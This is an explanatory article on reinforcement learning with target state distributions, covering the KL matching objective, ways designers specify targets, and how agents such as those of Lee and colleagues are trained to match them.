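# Target state distributions as objectives for learning agents, and how hand-chosen reward terms distort them

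## What does it mean to give an agent a target distribution over states?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions by letting it act, observe what happens and adjust. The program's goal is usually set by a reward, a number it receives at each step and learns to make as large as possible over time. In distribution matching, the designer instead specifies a probability distribution for how often the program should be in each situation, and training pushes its behaviour toward those frequencies. Researchers have used this approach mostly for exploration, where a robot should try everything within reach before it is given a task.

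### Where a policy spends its time

Suppose a robot works in a building with two rooms, a workshop and a storeroom. Its state is the room it is in. At each step it takes one of two actions, staying or crossing to the other room. The dynamics are the rules for how an action in one state leads to the next state. Here crossing always works, but if it failed one time in ten, the dynamics would give the probability of each possible next state. An episode is one run from start to reset, and this robot's episodes begin in the workshop and last ten steps. The policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the robot chooses an action in each state. The agent is the program that follows the policy and improves it.

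Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step in the workshop and nothing for the storeroom. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard account, in which the agent's goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Here, that policy is to stay in the workshop for all ten steps, which earns a total reward of 10.

Leave the reward aside and count where the robot spends its time. The state distribution of a policy, ρ(s), is the average share of an episode that the policy spends in state s. (Papers also call it the state marginal or the state occupancy.) For an episode of T steps, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, define it as

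ρ(s) = E[ (1/T) Σₜ 1(sₜ = s) ]

where 1(sₜ = s) equals 1 if the agent is in state s at step t and 0 if it is elsewhere, and E averages over the randomness in the starting state, the policy and the dynamics.

A robot that always stays has a state distribution of 100% workshop. One that crosses at every step splits its time evenly between the two rooms. A robot that ignores its current room and picks the workshop with probability 2/3 at each step spends, on average, exactly 70% of its time in the workshop and 30% in the storeroom, because the first of the ten steps is always in the workshop and an average of six of the other nine are too.

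If the robot chooses its actions based only on its current room and never randomises, it can spend only 100%, 50% or 10% of its time in the workshop. To achieve a 70/30 split, it must either take time into account or choose some actions at random. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) restates a general result of this kind for the goal of spreading time as evenly as possible over states. Some policy that depends only on the current state always does this as well as any other policy, but in general it has to be random.

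Papers define the state distribution slightly differently. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, let the episode run forever and give later steps less weight, whereas Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues count every step of a finite episode equally. When episodes are short, the starting state makes up a noticeable share of the total. For example, the two-room robot starts in the workshop and spends at least a tenth of its time there under any policy.

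A reward that depends only on the state is a poor way to specify a 70/30 split. The expected total reward is T times the average of r(s) under ρ, so each extra step in the room with the higher reward adds the same amount. If either the workshop or the storeroom gives more reward, the best policy spends as much time there as possible. If they give the same reward, every split is equally good, including 70/30. Lee and colleagues make a related point about exploration: for any fixed reward, some policy without randomness is optimal, so optimising a fixed reward need not produce a policy that keeps exploring.

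### The matching objective

Write p*(s) for the target distribution, the one the designer asks for. To compare it with ρ, Lee and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(ρ || p*) = Σ ρ(s) log( ρ(s) / p*(s) )

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Distribution matching means finding the policy that makes it as small as possible. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio and changing the sign gives, in one line,

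−KL(ρ || p*) = Σ ρ(s) log p*(s) − Σ ρ(s) log ρ(s) = E_ρ[log p*(s)] + H(ρ)

so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising a sum of two parts. The first part is the average of log p*(s) over the states the agent visits, and it is high when the agent keeps to states the target makes likely. H(ρ) is the state entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its time. It is zero when the agent sits in a single state and largest when it visits all states equally.

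Both parts are necessary. Suppose the target is for the robot to spend 70% of its time in the workshop and 30% in the storeroom. Using natural logarithms, log 0.7 is −0.357 and log 0.3 is −1.204. The results for four ways the robot could divide its time are as follows.

| Time in workshop | Average of log p* | State entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| 90% | −0.441 | 0.325 | −0.116 |
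| 70% | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.780 | 0.693 | −0.087 |

The average of log p* alone is highest in the first row, where the robot spends the whole episode in the workshop, although the designer asked for it to be there 70% of the time. Entropy alone is highest in the last row. Only their sum is highest at 70/30, where it equals zero because the divergence is zero.

Lee and colleagues state that, in general, an agent trained without the entropy term converges on the mode of the target, its single most likely state. Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, point to a method built this way, DisCo RL, which takes a goal distribution as input and trains on the average log-probability without the entropy term. They describe it as essentially ordinary reward maximisation, and note that its creators say the same. An agent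 that is given a distribution as input will therefore not necessarily match it.

The two parts can also be combined into a single number per state, log p*(s) − log ρ(s), which Lee and colleagues call a pseudo-reward. For the robot that spends 90% of its time in the workshop, the pseudo-reward is log(0.7/0.9), or −0.25, in the workshop and log(0.3/0.1), or +1.10, in the storeroom. The storeroom's pseudo-reward is positive because the robot has spent too little time there. The pseudo-rewards change as the robot's behavior changes, and both are zero when it splits its time 70/30.

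An ordinary reward does not change like this, so Lee and colleagues say that maximising the pseudo-reward is not, strictly, a reinforcement learning problem. It requires a special training procedure. The same complication arises in the wider class of objectives that are concave functions of the state distribution, which is now a research area. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) handles it by re-estimating the reward from the agent's current occupancy at each policy update.

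The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. The robot that never leaves the workshop scores 0.357, a modest error, with ρ first, but its score is infinite with p* first, because the target gives 30% to a room the robot never enters. Hazan and colleagues list both versions and note that, for a uniform target, the second may force more even coverage. The version that Lee and colleagues chose penalizes the agent relatively lightly for neglecting part of the target, but heavily for spending time in states that the target makes very unlikely.

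### Entropy over states and entropy over actions

Readers who know some reinforcement learning will have met entropy before, in a different place. Standard maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, of which the algorithm in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) is a widely used example, adds to the reward a bonus for randomness in the choice of action. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set the two objectives side by side. In the notation used here they are

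action entropy: E[ r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)) ]

state entropy: E[ r(s, a) ] + α H(ρ)

where π(·|s) is the policy's distribution over actions in state s and α, the entropy coefficient, sets how much the bonus counts against the reward. With log p*(s) as the reward and α equal to 1, the second line is the matching objective. The first line is something else, whatever the reward.

The two-room robot shows that action entropy and state entropy can differ widely. A robot that crosses at every step is completely predictable, so its action entropy is zero, but it divides its time evenly between the rooms, so its state entropy is as large as it can be. Conversely, a robot that picks its motor commands at random in a long corridor has high action entropy but low state entropy, because it mostly jitters near its starting point.

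To test that second case, Lee and colleagues placed a simulated agent at the centre of several long, radiating hallways, gave it a target that put equal probability on the end of each hallway, and counted how many ends it reached during training. With three, five or seven hallways, the agent trained by distribution matching fully explored about 60% of them, while an agent trained with Soft Actor-Critic rarely explored more than 20%. Even in this toy environment, which separates the two methods cleanly, the matching agent missed about two in five hallways.

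Ashlag and colleagues found a related difference on a robot manipulation task. They trained agents with either action entropy or state entropy, then put an obstacle across the best path. Action entropy tends to spread an agent's randomness along one dominant route, so the agent can fail badly when something blocks that route. The agent trained with state entropy had learned to use more of the space and often went around the obstacle. This advantage shrank when the researchers used few trial runs to evaluate the policy during training.

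### Where the idea came from, and why a designer might want it

Hazan and colleagues asked what an agent could usefully learn with no reward signal at all. They proposed objectives that depend only on how often the agent visits each state. Their leading example was to make the state distribution as uniform as possible. They tested this on three simulated systems (a car in a valley, a pendulum and a walking "ant") and reported that state entropy rose during training. They compressed the ant's 29-dimensional state to seven numbers so that they could count visits, so for the ant "uniform" meant uniform over the compressed states.

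The same paper lists minimising the KL divergence to a given distribution as one of several variants, and Lee and colleagues made it their main objective. If the target is uniform, log p*(s) is the same in every state, so the first part of the objective is constant and only the state entropy that Hazan and colleagues maximised remains. A designer can use a non-uniform target to pass on what they already know, such as which states are unsafe or which matter more for later tasks.

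The main attraction is that it prepares an agent for tasks nobody has specified yet. Lee, Sun and Abbeel compare it with pre-training in language and vision, where a model learns from a large general dataset and then adapts to a particular job with little further data. An agent that has learned to cover the whole state space will at least run into a later task's reward, even if the reward exists in only a few states. There is some evidence that this works. The matching agents of Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues controlled a simulated robot arm that had to find an unknown goal position for a block. Their success rate was 20% higher than that of the next best exploration method, and they reached that method's level in a quarter of the episodes.

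Coverage can be worth having for its own sake. The same researchers gave a real three-fingered robot hand a target in which every angle of a rotating handle was equally likely, and the hand learned to turn the handle further in both directions than it did with the alternative methods. The designer doesn't always have to write the target by hand. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes it from data and uses state-distribution matching to learn a policy for drawing samples from diffusion models, a type of generative model.

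Lee and colleagues suggest that a roboticist might assign small values of p*(s) to dangerous states regardless of the task. An agent that matches such a target will still visit those states occasionally. If they have a total target probability of 0.001 and episodes last 50 steps, an agent that matches the target perfectly will spend an average of one step in danger every twenty episodes. That rate may be acceptable if the danger is a block sliding off a table, but probably not if it is a collision with a person.

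### Targets made of parts

Anyone can write down a target distribution over two rooms. The simulated arm's state is a list of 28 numbers covering positions, velocities and orientations, and nobody assigns a probability to every combination of those. Designers instead write a reward function, which they build by adding terms together. A shaping term is one that the designer adds by hand to guide or restrain behaviour, in addition to the term that defines the task. For example, an action penalty subtracts reward in proportion to the squared size of the action, and a joint-velocity penalty does so when a robot's joints move fast. A term's weight is the number it is multiplied by before the terms are added.

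Lee and colleagues built their targets this way. They describe the arm's target as uniform over the whole state space, except for low probability where the block has fallen off the table, and they also specify that actions should be small and the arm close to the block. To implement this, they add three reward terms with weights 20, 1 and 0.1, then exponentiate the sum to turn it into a distribution. For the robot hand, they added shaping terms that lower the probability of fast joint movement and of joint positions far from the starting pose.

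Each of these additions is sensible on its own; engineers have good reasons not to want a robot that thrashes about. But in a target distribution, a penalty that differs between states changes how often the agent should be in them, by an amount that depends on a hand-chosen weight. A target assembled from such terms may therefore not be the distribution the designer meant. A designer used to ordinary reward maximisation could easily think a mild penalty harmless, because there it may leave the best policy unchanged.

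## How do designers write down the distribution they want?

Designers can write a target distribution by exponentiating a weighted sum of reward terms. They can also specify it more directly by making it uniform, centring it on a goal, sketching it with a short program, supplying examples of good states or drawing it on a map. Every method leaves some choices unstated, and those choices still affect what the agent learns.

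### Uniform over which coordinates?

Designers usually default to a uniform target. Lee and colleagues use one in most cases, and treat it as the natural choice when the designer has no prior information. The designer still has to choose which coordinates the target covers and the range of each. A joint's velocity, for example, has no obvious upper limit, but the designer has to set one because no probability distribution is uniform over an unlimited range.

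Designers often define the target distribution over only a few of the state's coordinates. Lee and colleagues' handle-turning robot hand has a state of 12 numbers, which encode nine finger-joint angles and the handle's orientation, but the uniform part of its target covered only the handle's angle. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, call the chosen coordinates the task space. In their example, the state of a rover exploring flat ground includes its position and heading, but the task space is position alone, so any mix of headings is acceptable.

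The choice of coordinates matters even when two sets of coordinates describe the same thing. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) includes experiments on a simulated arm with two links, of length 0.1 and 0.11, that swing in a plane. If both joints can turn freely and every combination of joint angles is equally likely, the fingertip spends about 20% of its time in the outermost tenth of the area it can reach, and another 20% in the innermost tenth. Each figure would be 10% if the fingertip covered the area evenly. "Uniform over joint angles" and "uniform over fingertip positions" are therefore different targets, so writing only "uniform" leaves the designer's target ambiguous.

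### Goals, sketches and samples

When the task is to reach a goal, the designer can centre a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution on it. Ni and colleagues tried this on the two-link arm with two target distributions over fingertip positions, a single Gaussian and an equal mixture of two Gaussians around two goals. Each Gaussian had a standard deviation of 0.05, about a quarter of the arm's reach.

The Gaussian's width determines how much time the arm should spend at each distance from the goal. An arm that matched the single Gaussian perfectly would spend 61% of its time more than one standard deviation from the goal, so a designer who wants the arm to reach the goal and stay there needs a much narrower target. The Gaussian also covers only two of the eight numbers in the arm's state and does not specify how fast the fingertip should move. Because Ni and colleagues put the goals at the edge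 of the arm's reach, about 55% of the single Gaussian's probability lies where the fingertip cannot go.

Ni and colleagues also point out that the target's probabilities do not always have to add up to one. If the KL divergence has the agent's distribution first, as in Lee and colleagues' objective, multiplying the target by a constant does not change which policy is best, so an unnormalised density (a function proportional to the distribution) is enough. A designer can then specify that one state should be twice as likely as another without working out the probability of either. Exponentiated rewards can be used as targets for the same reason.

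Some behaviours are easier to draw than to describe with a formula. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, wrote short Python scripts that generated points where the agent should be, and trained policies to match the distribution of those points. One script produced 8,000 points along a wave on the surface of an imaginary cylinder. A simulated arm with seven joints learned to trace the wave with its tip.

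The target distribution for their pushing task is harder to write down. The arm must move to an object and push it to a goal, so the distribution covers the arm tip's position in three dimensions and the object's position in two. For each of 200 imaginary episodes, the script places the object at a random starting point at least 0.17 units from the goal. It generates 50 points along a straight line from the arm's initial position to the object, which stays at its starting point. It then adds 50 points with both the arm and the object close to the goal.

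This sketch omits the last stretch of the push. In some of the generated points the object is at least 0.17 from the goal, and in nearly all the others it is within 0.06. Any policy that completes the task has to move the object through the gap between these distances, where the target puts almost no probability. Generating 50 points for each phase also means the arm should spend half its time approaching the object and half at the goal, which the designers may not have cared about. Ghasemipour and colleagues call the trained behaviour intriguing, given how little guidance it took, but far from what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the task's own reward.

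A designer can also collect the points instead of generating them. Furuta and colleagues list expert data, alongside uniform targets and scripted sketches, as a source of target distributions. The advantage of expert recordings over a sketch is that at least one policy, the expert's, can produce the distribution. But the recordings do not separate what the expert meant to do from what happened by accident. If a human demonstrator pauses between attempts, the pauses become part of the target. Samples also represent rare events poorly. With 1,000 recorded states, a designer cannot reliably distinguish a state that should never occur from one that should occur once in every 100,000 steps.

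Active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, uses a target distribution to represent what an agent wants. The designer writes down "prior preferences", usually a distribution over the agent's observations rather than over states of the world. The agent then favours actions that it predicts will lead to the preferred observations, and actions that reduce its uncertainty. Because the preferences concern observations, they may not specify how the agent should produce those observations. An agent that prefers a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could heat the room or hold the thermometer near a lamp.

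### Importance maps in ergodic control

Ergodic control is a branch of robotics that plans movements to match a map of where a robot should spend its time. A trajectory is ergodic if, in the long run, the robot spends the share of its time in each region that the map assigns to that region. Sun and colleagues see this as a convenient way to specify behaviour, since the designer says where the robot should go and how often, without dictating a path. The map can be a grid of numbers, a formula or a set of samples.

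Comparing a path with a map takes some care, because the path is a thin line and the map covers an area. The first measure that researchers proposed for this, which is still one of the most common, breaks both of them down into waves of different lengths. For a corridor of length L, the waves are

f_k(x) = cos(kπx/L) / h_k,  for k = 0, 1, 2, …

where h_k is a scaling constant. Waves with a small k are long and capture the broad layout, and waves with a large k capture fine detail. Each wave has an average value under the map and an average value along the trajectory:

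c_k = ∫ f_k(x) p*(x) dx

φ_k = (1/T) ∫ f_k(s(t)) dt

Here p* is the map, scaled so that it totals one, s(t) is the robot's position at time t, and the second integral runs over the whole duration T. These averages are called Fourier coefficients. The ergodic measure is a weighted sum of their squared differences:

D = Σ λ_k (φ_k − c_k)²,  with λ_k = 1/(1 + k²) for a corridor

In two or more dimensions, each combination of wave numbers has its own wave, and the weights fall off faster. In every case, mismatches in the broad layout count more than mismatches in the detail.

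For example, suppose the workshop and the storeroom lie end to end in a corridor of length 1. The map gives 70% of the time to the left half and 30% to the right half, spread evenly within each. For the longest wave, k = 1, the map's coefficient is 0.36. A robot that spreads its time evenly over the whole corridor has a coefficient of 0, and one that covers only the left half has a coefficient of 0.90. With λ₁ = 1/2, this wave adds 0.065 to the first robot's score and 0.146 to the second's. The shorter waves add less than 3% to either figure, so the second robot correctly scores as further from the map.

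The KL divergence can become infinite when an agent enters a region with zero probability, but D stays finite, so leaving an area of the map blank makes the robot less likely to enter it but doesn't rule it out. Computing D takes far more computation as the number of dimensions grows. With ten waves per dimension, a two-dimensional map needs 100 coefficients, while the 28-dimensional state of Lee and colleagues' simulated arm would need 10²⁸. Sun and colleagues recommend D for real-time use in two or three dimensions, and describe alternatives whose computation grows more slowly.

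People can also draw these maps by hand while the robots are working. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, built a touchscreen on which an operator marks areas for a swarm of robots to explore or avoid. The software turns the drawing into a grid of numbers and sends it to every robot. The operator does not assign robots to locations. The same map works for any number of robots, even if some drop out, because the robots pool their coefficients and compare the swarm's average with the map. Meyer and colleagues demonstrated this with up to 50 simulated robots.

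The software converts the operator's drawing to numbers by giving cells in an attraction area a value of 1 and blank cells a random value below 0.001. If the operator also marks an area to avoid, the cells in that area get 0 and the blank cells get 0.5 instead, which the operator might not expect. The software then rescales all the values to total one.

If the operator marks only 10% of the map as an attraction area, that area receives more than 99% of the probability. If the operator then marks another 5% as an area to avoid, the value of each cell in the unmarked 85% rises from almost nothing to 0.5, and the attraction area's share of the probability falls to 19%. The swarm should then spend most of its time in unmarked places, even though the operator only added a small area to avoid.

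The system then keeps ten coefficients per dimension, which blurs any detail much narrower than a tenth of the map's width. A thin strip marked "avoid" could largely disappear. Meyer and colleagues use a separate planner on each robot to handle obstacles and speed limits, so they don't rely on the map to prevent collisions.

### A target for goals that nobody knows yet

So far we have assumed that the designer knows where the agent should spend its time, but in exploration they may know only which goals are likely to come up later. Lee and colleagues worked out what the target distribution should be in that case.

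Suppose someone will pick a goal g from a known distribution p_g, and the agent has to find it, without knowing what it is, in as few episodes as possible. If each episode reaches the goal with probability P(g), the search takes 1/P(g) episodes on average. For an agent that matches its target, P(g) is at least p*(g), because p*(g) is the chance of finding the agent at the goal at one randomly chosen step, and an episode has many steps. The expected search time is therefore no more than

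F(p*) = Σ p_g(g) / p*(g)

with the sum running over the possible goals. To minimise F while keeping the total of p* equal to one, the ratio p_g(g)/p*(g)² has to be the same for every goal. The best target is therefore proportional to the square root of p_g(g).

For example, two goals might have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The square roots of these probabilities are 0.949 and 0.316, a ratio of three to one, so the agent should spend 75% of its time at the likely goal and 25% at the unlikely one. The bound is then 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 episodes. Copying the goal probabilities with a 90/10 split gives a bound of 2 episodes, as does ignoring them and splitting the time evenly. Copying does no better because the agent spends too little time at the unlikely goal, which makes the searches for it very long.

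The result is a useful guide, but it minimises an upper bound on the search time, not the search time itself. An agent that visits both goals in every episode always finds the right one in a single episode, however it divides its time. The bound is exact only when the agent spends each episode entirely at one goal or entirely away from it. Lee and colleagues also extend the result to goals that count as reached when the agent comes within some distance of them. The target is then the square root of a smoothed version of p_g, but one step of the derivation replaces the total probability near a goal with the density at a single point, so the extension is an approximation unless the goals are well separated.

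### When even coverage teaches the agent nothing

If every state is equally likely to be the goal, the square-root target is uniform, which partly justifies uniform coverage as the usual default. But an agent may also explore to learn how its world works. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a three-state example in which uniform coverage fails completely at this.

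The agent begins in a start state, and its first action moves it to state 0 or state 1, where it stays forever. It is in one of two possible worlds but does not know which. The action TEST leads to state 0 in the first world and state 1 in the second, so the agent can learn which world it is in by taking TEST once. The action RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing about the world by taking it.

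Viteri and colleagues score each policy by its state entropy, giving later steps less weight. Suppose the discounting gives the start state 10% of the total weight. An agent that chooses RANDOM has a state distribution of 10%, 45% and 45%, and an entropy of 0.95. In a given world, TEST always leads to the same state, so an agent that chooses it has a distribution of 10%, 90% and 0%, and an entropy of 0.33. The policy with the highest state entropy therefore always chooses RANDOM, and however long it runs, the agent can predict the result of TEST no better than chance.

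Changing the target over the three states does not help. Any target that favours state 0 makes TEST look better in the first world and worse in the second. Averaged over the two worlds, the log-probability part of the matching objective is the same for TEST and RANDOM, whatever the target, and RANDOM always has the higher entropy. So RANDOM is the better match in at least one of the worlds. TEST is informative because the state the agent reaches depends on the world, and a fixed list of state shares cannot describe that dependence. An active-inference agent that considered both worlds equally likely and both end states equally desirable would choose TEST, because its objective includes a separate term for reducing uncertainty.

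The example is deliberately extreme and covers a single run with no resets. Viteri and colleagues say that training with repeated resets is a different situation. A learner that tries both actions over many episodes will probably discover what TEST does, even if its final policy never takes that action. The high entropy of RANDOM also comes entirely from averaging over runs, since in any one run the agent leaves the start state and then stays still. The example still shows that covering states evenly and learning about the world are separate aims.

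### What shares of time leave out

Lee and colleagues stress that their objective concerns a distribution over states, not trajectories, so much of what happens in an episode drops out.

A target distribution over states does not specify the order in which an agent visits them. A robot that spends five steps in the workshop and then five in the storeroom has the same state distribution as one that switches rooms at every step, although the first robot crosses once and the second crosses nine times. If the robot must fetch a part from the storeroom before it can start work, a designer cannot express that requirement with a target over the two rooms. The target does not specify timing either. Over ten steps, a robot that visits the storeroom in steps 2 to 4 exactly matches a target of 70% workshop and 30% storeroom, and so does one that visits in steps 8 to 10. A designer who needs the robot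 in the storeroom for a delivery at step 9 cannot use the target to require the second schedule.

The state distribution is also an average over episodes, so it can hide large differences between them. One robot might spend seven steps in the workshop and three in the storeroom in every episode. Another might stay in the workshop throughout two-thirds of its episodes, and in the rest move to the storeroom after the first step and stay there. Both have a 70/30 split. This matters more when some states are dangerous. An agent can match a target probability of 0.001 for dangerous states through brief, scattered lapses, or through one episode in every thousand that is dangerous from beginning to end, provided episodes can start in such a state. Ergodic control largely avoids this problem because it scores each trajectory separately. The score still doesn't depend on the order of states, so reversing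 a trajectory leaves it unchanged.

The state distribution also doesn't determine how the agent should act. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that two different policies can easily have identical state distributions. For example, a robot might drive around a circular track at constant speed, with its position as the state. It spends equal time at every point whether it goes clockwise or anticlockwise, so both directions match a uniform target.

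Designers can recover much of this by adding information to the state. Adding velocity separates the two directions around the track, and adding whether the robot is carrying a part separates work done before the fetch from work done after it. Designers can also set a target over pairs of states and actions. Dividing each pair's share by its state's share gives the probability of taking that action in that state, which determines any policy that looks only at the current state. A designer could even use such a target to specify TEST in the three-state example, but only if they already knew that TEST was the informative action.

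These additions give the designer more numbers to get right. With a ten-step clock in its state, the two-room robot needs a target with twenty entries instead of two. Each step is a tenth of the episode, so a policy can match the target only if the two entries for each step add up to 0.1.

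## How does an agent learn to match a target, and which targets can it not match?

An agent can learn to match a target distribution if it gets more reward in states that its earlier policies visited too rarely. This works well in small simulated worlds and less exactly on robots. Some targets are impossible for any learning method to match, because the dynamics link the time an agent spends in one state to the time it spends in others. When that happens, the designer's choice of divergence determines which distribution the agent learns instead. An agent that matches its target on average may still be far from it in a single episode.

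### Rewarding the states an agent has neglected

The pseudo-reward log p*(s) − log ρ(s) changes with the policy's own state distribution, so Lee and colleagues hold it fixed during each round of training. They replace ρ(s) with a density model q(s), which estimates how often past policies visited each state. Starting from an untrained policy, they repeat four steps:

1. Fit q to a store of all the states the agent has visited so far.
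2. Set the reward in each state to log p*(s) − log q(s).
3. Train the policy on that reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Run the new policy, add the states it visits to the store, and save a copy of the policy.

At the end, the algorithm returns a random mixture of the saved policies. The agent picks one of them at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends.

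A short identity shows why q can stand in for ρ:

E_ρ[log p*(s) − log q(s)] = −KL(ρ || p*) + KL(ρ || q)

The last term is zero when q equals ρ and positive otherwise. If the density model always minimizes the left side, q equals ρ and only the matching objective remains. Lee and colleagues therefore treat training as a two-player game in which the policy is trained to raise the left side and the density model to lower it. This assumes that the density model can represent the state distribution of every policy.

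### Why the agent has to average over its past

The simplest way to play this game is to fit the density model q to the latest policy only, train a new policy against it, and repeat. This fails for the two-room robot, whose target is 70% workshop and 30% storeroom. Its first policy stays in the workshop for all ten steps. The density model then gives the storeroom almost no probability, so the reward there is very high, and the next policy crosses at once and spends 90% of its time in the storeroom. Now the reward is log(0.7/0.1), or +1.95, in the workshop and log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10, in the storeroom, so the next policy stays in the workshop the whole time. The policies keep alternating between spending 100% and 10% of their time in the workshop, and none comes near the 70% target.

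If q is fitted to all past states instead, the swings cancel out:

| Policies so far | Workshop's share of the store | Reward in workshop | Reward in storeroom | Best next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100% | −0.36 | Very high | Cross and remain there |
| Stay, cross | 55% | +0.24 | −0.41 | Stay |
| Stay, cross, stay | 70% | 0 | 0 | Any |

After three rounds the store matches the target exactly. Every policy then earns the same reward, as the last row shows, so the most recent policy could be any policy at all. The algorithm returns a mixture of the policies because only the mixture has the right distribution.

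Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play, and it provably converges in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Hazan and colleagues derive a similar algorithm that keeps a weighted mixture of policies. Each round, they compute the slope of the objective at the mixture's current state distribution, train a policy with that slope as the reward, and add the policy to the mixture with a small fixed weight. For the matching objective, the slope is log p*(s) − log ρ(s) − 1, which is the pseudo-reward minus a constant. They prove that the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states, assuming that each round's training finds a nearly optimal policy and that the slope is bounded. The matching objective's slope is not bounded, because −log ρ(s) grows without limit in states the agent has hardly visited, so a designer has to smooth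 the objective first.

Another remedy is to change the policy only slightly before recomputing the reward. Over a small step, a curved objective such as the KL divergence is nearly linear, so it behaves almost like an ordinary reward. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many popular training algorithms already limit the size of each update. This approach produces a single policy rather than a mixture, but with neural networks it is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, and Milosevic and Scherf tested it only in very small simulated worlds.

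The version that Lee and colleagues ran on robots departs from the theory. They used only the latest density model, whereas fictitious play requires an average of all past ones. They first tried drawing uniformly from all saved policies, but this worked less well, possibly because the earliest ones had barely trained. For the simulated arm, they instead used ten saved policies and drew recent ones much more often.

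Their density model, a variational autoencoder, is also approximate. This neural network compresses a state into a short code and then reconstructs the state from it. They take −log q(s) to be half the squared reconstruction error plus a constant, so a state counts as rare if the network reconstructs it badly. This should separate new states from familiar ones. But two familiar states can have equally small errors even if the agent visits one ten times as often as the other, and matching the target exactly requires distinguishing them.

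### What the experiments measured

The cleanest test took place in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, where Lee and colleagues could compute every model exactly. It has two hallways, and in most squares the agent's chosen move takes effect only one time in ten, with a random move otherwise. At the junction of the hallways is a "noisy TV", a square whose randomness the researchers could adjust. (The name comes from the idea that an agent rewarded for surprise could spend forever watching static.)

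The matching agent converged to a uniform distribution over squares. Agents trained with the alternatives, which included rewarding prediction errors, rarely visited states and random actions, all spent too much time around the noisy square. When the researchers increased the randomness, the matching agent's state entropy stayed high, while that of one prediction-based method fell. Without averaging over past policies, the matching method oscillated much as the two-room robot does, with the policy and the density model shifting in response to each other between the left and right halves of the world.

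Lee and colleagues trained each method for a million steps on Fetch, a simulated robot arm, and measured the entropy of the gripper and block positions. The matching agent's entropy was at least as high as that of every other method. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because only their method maximises state entropy. The matching agent also took 44% longer per training step than Soft Actor-Critic.

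Averaging seems to account for much of the benefit. Without it, the matching agent found hidden goals only about as fast as the best competing method, which rewards prediction error. Adding averaging to the competing methods helped them cover more states too. Training several policies at once, and rewarding each for going where the others do not, also sped up exploration, but it helped less when averaging was already in place.

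The researchers trained policies for D'Claw, a three-fingered robot hand, in simulation and ran them on the real hardware. They did five independent training runs per method, evaluated each over 100 episodes, and tested whether the matching agent turned the handle more than Soft Actor-Critic did. The one-sided p-values were 0.046 for the number of rotations, 0.019 for the furthest clockwise angle and 0.001 for the furthest anticlockwise angle. The rotation result is marginal, since a two-sided test would have given about 0.09. They did not report such tests against the other exploration methods, which are the closer rivals. They also trained both agents from scratch on the real hand for about nine hours, and the matching agent again covered a wider range of angles.

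These results show that the hand explored more, but total rotations and furthest angles are poor measures of how well it matched its uniform target. A hand that swung between the two extremes and rarely paused in the middle could do well on all of them.

Lee and colleagues tested matching directly in one experiment, using a Fetch target that made states with the block on the left half of the table more likely than states with it on the right. They compared the distribution of the block's horizontal position with the target. Over four training runs, the matching agent's error was about half that of Soft Actor-Critic. A method called Count, which divides the states into bins and rewards the agent for visiting rarely visited bins, did equally well. Count received the same log p*(s) reward and added −log of the visit frequency, so it had nearly the same objective with a cruder density model,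 which helps explain the result.

No method brought the error to zero. The experiment cannot show whether this was because the agents learned imperfectly or because the target was impossible to match. Every episode lasts at most 50 steps and starts with the block at the centre of the table, so the block has to spend some of its time there.

### EVE, a method that does not run the policy

The algorithms above need new rollouts, or trial runs of a policy, in every round to find out which states the latest policy visits. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) presents an algorithm for the related problem of visiting states as evenly as possible. The algorithm, EVE (for "eigenvector-based exploration"), needs no rollouts because it works directly from a table of the probabilities of moving between states.

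EVE gives every pair of a state and an action a positive score, u(s, a), and updates the scores repeatedly. In the simplest version the update is

u(s, a) ← √( F(s, a) / B(s, a) )

F is the average score of the next pair under a reference policy. B adds up 1/u over the pairs that can come immediately before (s, a), weighting each by its probability of leading to (s, a). A pair therefore scores highly if it leads to high-scoring pairs and low-scoring pairs are unlikely to lead to it. In each state, the new policy favours the actions with the highest scores. The scores also determine the long-run share of time the policy spends on each pair, so EVE can calculate that share without running the policy.

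The first solution is a compromise because it is penalized for departing from the reference policy. Adamczyk and colleagues remove the penalty by using each solution as the next reference policy and solving again. The penalty is zero once the solution matches its reference policy. They prove that the score updates converge and that repeating the process never lowers the entropy.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested EVE in a small gridworld with a cliff that sends the agent back to the start. Across five random initialisations, EVE reached higher entropy than the rollout methods in fewer updates and came close to the theoretical maximum. The rollout methods oscillated, as Lee and colleagues had reported, until Adamczyk's team blended each new reward with the previous one.

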